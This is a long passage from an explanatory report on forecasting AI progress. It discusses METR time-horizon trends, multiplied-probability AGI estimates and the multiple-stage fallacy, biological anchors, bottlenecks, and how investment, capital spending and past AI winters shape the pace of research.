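No rule determines which starting date to use for a trend line. A longer record gives a better estimate of a steady trend, and Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test properly. But if the rate changed in 2024, including earlier data gives the wrong current rate. A forecaster who uses only the data since 2024 is assuming, from only a few models, that the change was real and will last.

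The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. METR's new set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were the same or nearly the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

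Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. For each task, METR usually averages the times of the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had finished. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

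The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may exaggerate the rate of progress since 2024. The horizon grew from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. Over the next nine months it doubled about every 113 days, reaching 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5. These figures use only three models, whose estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, but they fit Fithian's finding.

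### What happens beyond 16 hours

METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in early 2026. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models had begun to complete some of the hardest. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from people doing them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

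In November 2026 METR published new measurements, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evidence for the exponential trend is therefore strongest for tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train models.

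Data from real work show a similar trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Those horizons are far below METR's figures for models released months earlier, but they imply a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range of METR's fits.

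The results look worse at higher reliability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. Four months is a short period, and researchers probably give agents different tasks as the agents improve. Still, forecasters should not assume that the horizon on METR's chart applies to real research.

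### When the trend breaks

Some breaks come from a new method. In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Developers reward such models for correct results, which trains them to work through a problem at length before answering. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that since the start of 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath from about 10% to about 25%. The gains came largely without bigger training runs, so the scaling laws of the time, which concerned the size of the model and its training text, did not predict them.

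The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, shows a change at about the same time. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The first reasoning model came out several months after April, so either something else contributed or the estimated date is a little early. A statistical fit that assumes one break will always produce a date for it, and noise in the scores can easily shift that date by months.

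Anthropic's own version of the index may have sped up again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two of METR's doubts: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like a break. Outsiders cannot judge this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

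A trend can also slow down. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and levels off later. METR reports no sign of levelling off in its data and prefers an exponential fit, but it also explains that the data could not reveal a ceiling in advance, because tiny differences in measurements early in an S-curve lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

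Famous examples are a poor guide to how common sudden advances are in other technologies. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) instead used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each of 29 abilities, such as memory chip speed, they tracked the level reached by the best 1% of products and counted a year as an advance if that level improved by more than about 26%. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement on average.

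So the frontier for a single component usually moves in steps. But the 77.8% does not show that a special process bunches progress together. In the larger sample of 204 abilities, advances occurred in about 11% of years. If advances came at random at that rate, about 89% of episodes would last one year. The 79.3% is also partly a result of how the periods were selected, because each one starts with a year chosen for its large gain.

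M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the steps. One model used only the history of each frontier. Another added twenty indicators from the catalogues, such as how many products each manufacturer offered and how the typical product was changing. This made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. When the larger model gave a chance between 20% and 30%, an advance followed only 10.7% of the time. Even the simpler model, with a Brier score of 0.0980, did slightly worse than forecasting 11% every time regardless of the component, which would have scored 0.0975. Choosing 11% would, however, have required knowing the average rate in advance. Market information might still help, since the catalogues contained no prices or sales.

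## What happens to the uncertainty when several fields must succeed?

The next advance in a single component is hard to forecast, and progress in AI depends on many components and several fields. Developers need better algorithms, more and faster chips, electricity to run them and data to train on. AI that does physical work also needs capable robots, and AI that speeds up medicine still needs somebody to run laboratory experiments. Each field has its own open question, such as how long algorithms will keep improving at their recent rate or whether robots' hands will improve as fast as language models have.

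The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in an online AI magazine, covers most of these fields together. Some of its technical worries are out of date. It relayed an analyst firm's view that another tenfold increase in training compute was impractical, but at fivefold growth a year, developers achieve a tenfold increase in about a year and a half. It also cited a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, think developers may overcome that shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves. The essay's main claim, that the obstacles to AI progress are "stronger together than they are apart", has aged better. How much stronger depends on how the fields combine.

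### When every step has to work

Suppose a result requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A forecaster who gives each of five independent steps a 70% chance of success should still expect the whole to fail, because the chance that all five succeed is 17%. Small errors in the steps also become large ones in the total. If the chance for each step is really 90%, the chance of overall success rises to 59%.

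Errors in the estimates for each step partly cancel if the forecaster is too high on some steps and too low on others. With random errors of about ten points in each step, the estimated chance that every step succeeds would typically fall between 25% and 43%. But a forecaster who is optimistic about chips is often optimistic about algorithms too, and then the errors all go in the same direction.

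Steps may also succeed or fail for a shared reason. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each step has a 98% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 62% chance. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all five succeed is now 50%. If the first four succeed, the fifth has a 93% chance, because four successes are good evidence that the problem is easy. The chance of all five is therefore the product of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. In the extreme case where the five steps either all succeed or all fail, the chance of all five succeeding is 80%.

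Success rates in drug development are published by stage, so people can check this kind of calculation there. Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 trials test whether it works against a disease, and Phase 3 trials test whether it works in more patients and how it compares with the alternatives. Regulators then decide whether to approve it. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* summarises an industry study of the years 2006 to 2015 that multiplied the success rates for each stage. About 63.2% of programmes moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 30.7% moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 49.6% of those in Phase 3 went on to approval. Multiplying these rates gives a 9.6% chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval.

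Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, followed 41,040 company programmes, each testing one drug against one disease, from Phase 1 to the end and found that 13.8% led to approval. When they multiplied the success rates for each stage from the same data, they got 6.9%, half as much.

Incomplete records explain the difference. Some drugs had reached Phase 3 with no trace of a Phase 2 trial, usually because the data were missing but sometimes because the company had skipped the phase, as Biogen did with an Alzheimer's drug. These drugs had by definition got past Phase 2, so leaving them out made that phase look harder than it was. (In a *Corrigendum* (2018), Wong and colleagues said that some of their figures for Phases 2 and 3 were wrong, but they did not list the overall rates among the errors.)

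The 13.8% is also an average over very different cases. Approval rates were 3.4% for cancer programmes and 33.4% for infectious-disease vaccine programmes. The rate for cancer drugs was 1.7% in 2012 and 8.3% in 2015. A forecaster who chose the wrong category could therefore be out by a factor of ten, and one who relied on figures three years old could be out by a factor of five. These errors are possible even with tens of thousands of past cases, and nobody has a comparable record for the steps to AGI.

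### When one success is enough

Success is more likely when only one of several routes has to work, as with the rival methods in the atomic bomb project. If five routes each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% if they are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed or all fail together.

Drug companies depend on running many programmes. A single programme has a 13.8% chance of approval, but among 20 unrelated programmes with the same odds, the chance of at least one approval is about 95%.

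Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they roughly mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. Developers might scale up existing methods, find a fundamentally new one, combine large numbers of AI agents, or use AI to improve AI, and they could follow several routes at once. If each route had a 20% chance of working (an illustrative number) and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 59%. Their independence is doubtful, since a long shortage of computing power would probably hurt all four.

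A forecaster can also go wrong by listing too many routes to success, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one success. If the true chance for each is 5%, the total is 40%. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance when nothing similar has happened before. The number of routes also depends partly on how finely the forecaster divides them.

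### Quantities that multiply

Other forecasts multiply amounts. According to Genewein and colleagues, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much compute each year to do the same job. Together these give the growth in effective compute, the amount of compute adjusted for better algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

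They round this down to tenfold a year and warn that the uncertainties in the three factors compound.

Suppose an estimate is the product of three factors, each of which might be too high or too low by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, and independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined error is √3 × ln 3 = 1.90, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.90, or about 6.7. A central estimate of 1,000 would then have a range of roughly 150 to 6,700. If the three errors always went in the same direction, the factor would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the range would be 37 to 27,000.

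As with a single trend, an error in the growth rate compounds every year, so rounding the yearly growth factor from 11.25 down to 10 lowers the ten-year total by a factor of 3.2. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate in which algorithms improve about sixfold a year. Using 6 instead of 3 would double the yearly growth factor and multiply the ten-year total by 1,024.

### Biological anchors

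Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which put the median date at about 2050, depended on quantities like these. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she turned her estimate of the brain's computation into the compute needed to train a neural network of similar power, and reduced that figure to allow for future improvements in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes the last step, working out when developers would have that much, as simple division. More exactly, if developers have C₀ now, need C and see their supply grow by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

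log(C / C₀) / log(g)

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The following table starts from that figure. Its values for the other two quantities are illustrative, not Cotra's estimates.

| Operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Effective compute grows 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2035 | 2030 | 2027 |
| 10³³ | 2041 | 2034 | 2030 |
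| 10³⁶ | 2047 | 2039 | 2033 |

Two unknowns, the amount of compute required and the growth rate of effective compute, are enough to move the date by twenty years. The effect of an error in the first depends on the second. A thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about six years if effective compute triples each year, but by only three if it grows tenfold each year.

Scott Alexander, in the 2026 post, judges that the model's premises were impressively accurate but its conclusion was about twenty years too late. He compares that conclusion with current forecasts, since there is no agreed arrival date for AGI to check it against. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute AGI requires was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. If so, her careful work on the price and supply of computing could not make up for that error.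 Models of this kind also have several uncertain inputs, so a modeller who gets a date that seems absurd may keep adjusting them until the date looks reasonable.

### Delays and the slowest field

When steps must happen one after another, multiplying the chances that each finishes on schedule can badly underestimate the chance that the whole project finishes on time. Suppose there are five independent steps, and the time each takes follows a bell curve with an average of four years and a standard deviation of two. The chance that every step finishes within four years is one in 32, or 3%. But the chance that all five finish within 20 years is 50%, because an early finish on one step can make up for a late finish on another. The chance of finishing within 25 years is 87%, or 69% if the steps all run early or late together.

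Suppose the same five steps run side by side in five different fields, and the result needs all of them. An early finish in one field no longer helps, because the project has to wait for the last. The chance of finishing within four years is again 3%, and it reaches 50% only after about 6.3 years, though no single field is expected to need more than four.

The Gradient applies this reasoning to economic output, following the economist William Baumol, who wrote in the 1960s that the least productive sector can hold back growth in the whole economy. In its example, an economy produces only opinion essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double, since people who want a building will not accept an essay instead. If each unit of output originally takes half its labour in writing and half in construction, it now takes 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505 of the old labour,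 so output rises to 1.98 times its old level. Making writing 1,000 times faster would raise output to 2.00 times its old level. Making writing 100 times faster and construction twice as fast would raise it to 3.9 times.

A forecast of this economy would hardly change if its estimate for writing were off by a factor of ten, but a modest error about construction would spoil it. Language models have improved quickly and produced a great deal of data, so forecasters know most about the field that may matter least to the total. Robotics probably matters more, but Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts of it out of their report.

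Research can have slow steps too. In a passage quoted in The Gradient, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If a scientific paper requires somebody to read the literature and somebody to move liquids between test tubes, automating the reading still leaves a person moving the liquids. Regulation and habit can also slow progress. According to the Gradient essay, London still pays Underground train drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace some or all of their work has existed for decades.

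The argument assumes that nothing can substitute for the slow step, which is often true over a few years but less often over a few decades. Laboratories can replace some experiments with simulations, and a person who can't afford a new building may make do with a cheaper one. Slow steps also attract effort. Genewein and colleagues expect that any cognitive work that still needs people would become an economic bottleneck, which would increase the pressure to automate it. So the slowest field probably sets the pace in any given year, but a different field may be the slowest ten years later.

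### A 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043

A paper from 2023 applied step-by-step multiplication to AI and started a long argument about whether the method works. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, used a demanding definition, under which AI must be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each necessary step by 2043, given that the earlier ones had succeeded:

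| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks fast enough | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies can build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| No war, pandemic, depression or similar event delays AGI past 2043 | 38% |

The last row combines several separate estimates, so there are ten steps in all, and the product of their probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it would take unreasonably high probabilities to get above 10%. A total of 0.4% corresponds to a typical chance of 58% for each step. A typical chance of 79% would give 10%, and 93% would give about 50%. Someone who thinks they were around 20 points too pessimistic on the typical step will therefore get an answer 25 times as high.

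Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the steps were not really separate hurdles. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can do useful work with worse robots, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are, which gives one in 32 instead of the correct one in two. He thought a war over Taiwan or a chip shortage would make AGI harder and later, and that forecasters should add up such delays.

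Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their estimates were conditional, so they already allowed for the links between steps. Another reader had complained, in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, that cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production would tend to go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, and said that their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they had not assumed success on the earlier steps. Their figure for wars also covered only those bad enough to push AGI past 2043. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism because he had overlooked their discussion of AI that is far more efficient than the brain, but he thought conditional probabilities did not answer his main point. The last row of the table seems especially open to his objection, because a delay of five years matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in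 the five years before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that. They expected AGI, if it came in time, to come near the end of the period, so the 38% depends on their own pessimism about the other rows.

Both sides traced their disagreement to how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI systems can do most research by the mid-2030s, algorithms, chips and robots may improve together, and the later steps become much more likely once the first has succeeded.

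Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, had already criticized such estimates in general, calling the error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his account, which describes three mistakes. People multiply the probabilities of steps as if they were independent, and even those who know better find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after seeing several unlikely steps succeed. They overlook other ways of reaching the goal. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so dividing an event into enough stages can make it look unlikely, since six stages at 50% each give only 1.6%. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the election forecaster Nate Silver's six "stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, all of which Trump survived.

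Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities and could see only one realistic path from freezing to revival. He granted that it is hard to adjust later probabilities enough after imagining that earlier steps succeeded. He also admitted that his first attempt had the flaw Yudkowsky described, because he had listed so many kinds of "other" failure that their combined probability was 75%. But he defended the method, arguing that breaking an estimate into steps makes people think about each one and so protects them against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go as smoothly as planned.

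There is good evidence that people overrate long chains of likely steps, as Kaufman worried. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. Most preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. Most also chose the single draw over a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that has a 52% chance. So people also seem to underrate a collection of unlikely routes, which supports Yudkowsky's second point.

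Self-driving cars are a closer parallel to AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions that industry insiders had made about them since 1960, and according to The Gradient, all 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong. A self-driving car needs good perception, reliable behaviour in rare situations, permission from regulators and an acceptable price, and the insiders probably gave too little thought to how all four would arrive together.

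The dispute would be easier to settle with a count of how often multiplied estimates have turned out too low. In 2023 Christiano doubted that the method would do well on historical cases. Kaufman asked his readers for examples, and his own best one was the sales funnel, in which a company estimates what share of visitors will reach each stage of a purchase. He thought such estimates did much better than guessing the overall rate directly. A company can estimate each share from thousands of past visitors. In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", the estimate that lowered the total most was the 16% for cost, which rests on a disputed comparison between computers and the human brain. Raising that estimate alone to 50% would have made the total 1.25%, above the 1% limit in the title.

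## How does money shape the pace of AI research?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware spending contributes more to the growth of effective compute than cheaper chips do, and nearly as much as better algorithms. Spending can also change the most suddenly of the three, because a few companies and investors decide it.

### From results to money and back

A good research result attracts customers and investors. Their money buys compute and pays researchers, who can then try more ideas, and some of those ideas produce the next good result. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop.

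ChatGPT set off such a loop. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, the year it released the chatbot, and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. In a 2013 essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, listed such a "Sputnik moment" among the events that could speed AI up, but could not say whether or when one would come.

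Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations, not current revenue. A forecast of fast progress can therefore help bring that progress about if investors believe it, and a loss of confidence can slow research even while experiments are going well. Fisher and Severini (2025) similarly argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first.

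The loop also amplifies luck. Suppose a laboratory can afford ten projects a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and each success attracts enough money for ten projects the following year. The laboratory averages one success a year. But it has a 35% chance of having none in the first year and running out of money, and a 26% chance of having two or more and at least doubling its projects. Early luck affects every later budget, so by the tenth year the standard deviation of its annual successes is 3. A laboratory with a fixed budget for ten projects a year has the same average, but its standard deviation stays at 0.95.

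Real laboratories have reserves, and investors look at more than one year's results. They may also move money from an unlucky laboratory to a rival, so the field's total funding should vary less than any single laboratory's budget. This offsetting stops when investors lose faith in the whole field.

### If spending stopped growing

Suppose spending and algorithms grow as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 2.5-fold and threefold a year, but each dollar buys only 1.4 times as much computing power each year. Effective compute then grows by

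2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5

times a year. If spending stays level, the first factor becomes 1 and growth falls to

1 × 1.4 × 3 = 4.2

times a year. Spending would have to fall by about three-quarters every year to stop the growth altogether.

The 4.2 figure is probably too high over a longer period, because money also pays for the research that improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. In their rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year. If the two keep moving together, flat spending would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. Research effort would then grow only as compute got cheaper, by at most 1.4 times a year, so effective compute would grow by at most 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times a year.

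| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.5-fold a year | 10.5× | 2.9 years |
| Spending is level, algorithms improve as before | 4.2× | 4.8 years |
| Spending is level, algorithms improve 1.4-fold a year | 1.96× | 10.3 years |

Algorithmic progress would slow gradually, so the real delay from level spending would fall somewhere between the last two rows.

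Current estimates are somewhat higher than these illustrative figures. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. If algorithmic progress also multiplied effective compute by three each year, effective compute would grow 15.6-fold a year, or 4.5-fold if spending stayed level.

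The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold a year for the main training stage alone, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process. At tenfold, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year even if spending stayed level, roughly as fast as it would with threefold progress and rapidly growing budgets. So a forecaster who knew exactly what companies would spend could still be badly wrong about effective compute.

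### Why steady progress can need rising effort

In many fields, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research effort. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated research effort as an effective number of researchers, dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then divided the rate of progress by that number to get research productivity.

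"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as one of its cases. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year. The paper also found declines in agriculture and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halved about every 13 years.

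One likely reason steady progress takes more and more research effort is that researchers solve the easier problems first. Another is that a field that keeps only its best results must keep doubling its attempts to make equal gains every year.

Critics have disputed parts of this. Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the estimate for the whole economy uses a poor measure of innovation. That measure is total factor productivity, the output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and it can change for reasons unrelated to new ideas. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argued that a growing research workforce takes in less able researchers, so the average researcher produces less even if ideas are no harder to find. Teresa Fort and colleagues found in 2025 that American researchers' patenting productivity had risen, and that firms' growth had slowed for reasons unrelated to patents.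 Patents are a crude measure, though, and neither Guzey's objection nor Fort's finding explains why chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers. Ekerdt and Wu's point could explain some of it. The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. A chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, but forecasters extrapolate percentages.

By this measure, AI progress has depended more on rising research effort than chip progress did. Transistor density grew about five times as fast as the research effort behind it, while algorithmic efficiency grew only as fast as research effort in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. The comparison is loose because transistor density and algorithmic efficiency are different things. The ratio for AI would also be about two to one if algorithms really improve tenfold a year. Even so, AI's recent pace has required research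 budgets to grow at a rate that chipmakers never had to sustain.

### The money in 2026

Most of the money for AI goes into data centres and the chips inside them, which companies report as part of capital spending (spending on buildings and equipment). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, up from more than $640 billion in January. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts' consensus forecast for the year's AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. They had underestimated AI's largest input by a third, and other forecasters had misjudged its revenue.

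The table shows each company's third-quarter figures, mostly from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8B | −$33.5B | $220B |
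| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4B | −$9.1B | $195–205B |
| Microsoft | $45.2B | +$18.6B | $170B |
| Meta | $35B | −$2.1B | $135–145B |

The laboratories' own revenue is smaller but growing faster. Estimates by You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These figures are unaudited, and some come from press reports. The two companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic books the customer's full payment while OpenAI books only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. Anthropic has since published the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which should give outsiders firmer figures.

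Both companies still spend more than they earn. The Decoder, citing an analysis by The Information, reports that together they use up more than $30 billion of cash a year, mostly on training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

### Limits that money cannot remove quickly

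Companies cannot always turn planned spending into computing capacity. Microsoft had the money for its 2026 plan, but Fitzgerald reports that it cut the plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity.

Memory is one constraint, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and only a few companies make it. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 63% of the component costs of AI chips in the spring of 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Part of that rise may be because newer chips carry more memory, so the rise alone does not prove a shortage.

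Data centres take time to build and supply with electricity. The largest use close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. One of that size costs about $38 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that it takes about two years to build. When supply cannot keep up, extra spending partly raises prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which is unusual for equipment that is improving quickly. Spending also includes leases and power contracts for capacity that does not exist yet, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

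These delays make it possible to estimate fairly well how much computing power will be available in two years by counting the sites under construction, though nobody can say what researchers will discover with it. The delays also mean that a collapse in investment would not immediately reduce the supply of computing power.

### When the money went away

AI funding has collapsed before, in periods known as AI winters. The first began with machine translation. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown team, thought useful translation in some fields might be three to five years away. American government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation research over the next decade.

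In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review its results. In its 1966 report, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, with no prospect of useful systems soon. It recommended research on language and on tools to help translators, but the agencies largely stopped funding machine translation for more than a decade.

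Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI as a whole. In his 1973 report, Lighthill argued that methods that worked on small demonstration problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities a program must check multiplies as a problem grows. Donald Michie, who published a survey of researchers the same year, argued against him in a televised debate, but the council still cut its support for AI at all but a few universities. The US military's research agency also reduced its AI funding in the mid-1970s, though partly because Congress had told it to fund work with direct military uses.

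Private money drove the next boom, which was in expert systems. These programs applied rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check orders for its computers and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies followed, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. Many bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

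The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, after cheaper general-purpose computers became fast enough to do the same work. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, since someone had to revise thousands of rules whenever the business changed. They failed on cases no rule covered. The American military cut its AI spending again around the same time.

Paying customers did not protect the field from an AI winter in the 1980s, and a few useful products did not show that the rest would work. But neither AI winter stopped research. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential paper on backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, in 1986. Two winters in the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop would suggest about a 3% chance that one begins in any given year. That estimate is very weak because it is based on only two cases,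 from a time when governments and companies spent far less on AI.

### Which ideas get the money

Money also affects which kinds of AI improve. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 jump in revenue came from coding agents becoming good enough for customers to rely on. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to keep improving coding, so a forecaster should expect faster progress there than in abilities that few customers pay for.

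In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued that ideas often succeed because they suit existing computers and software, not because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations done at once. The ordinary processors of the time did calculations mostly one after another. Chips that do many calculations at once became common because people wanted better graphics in video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

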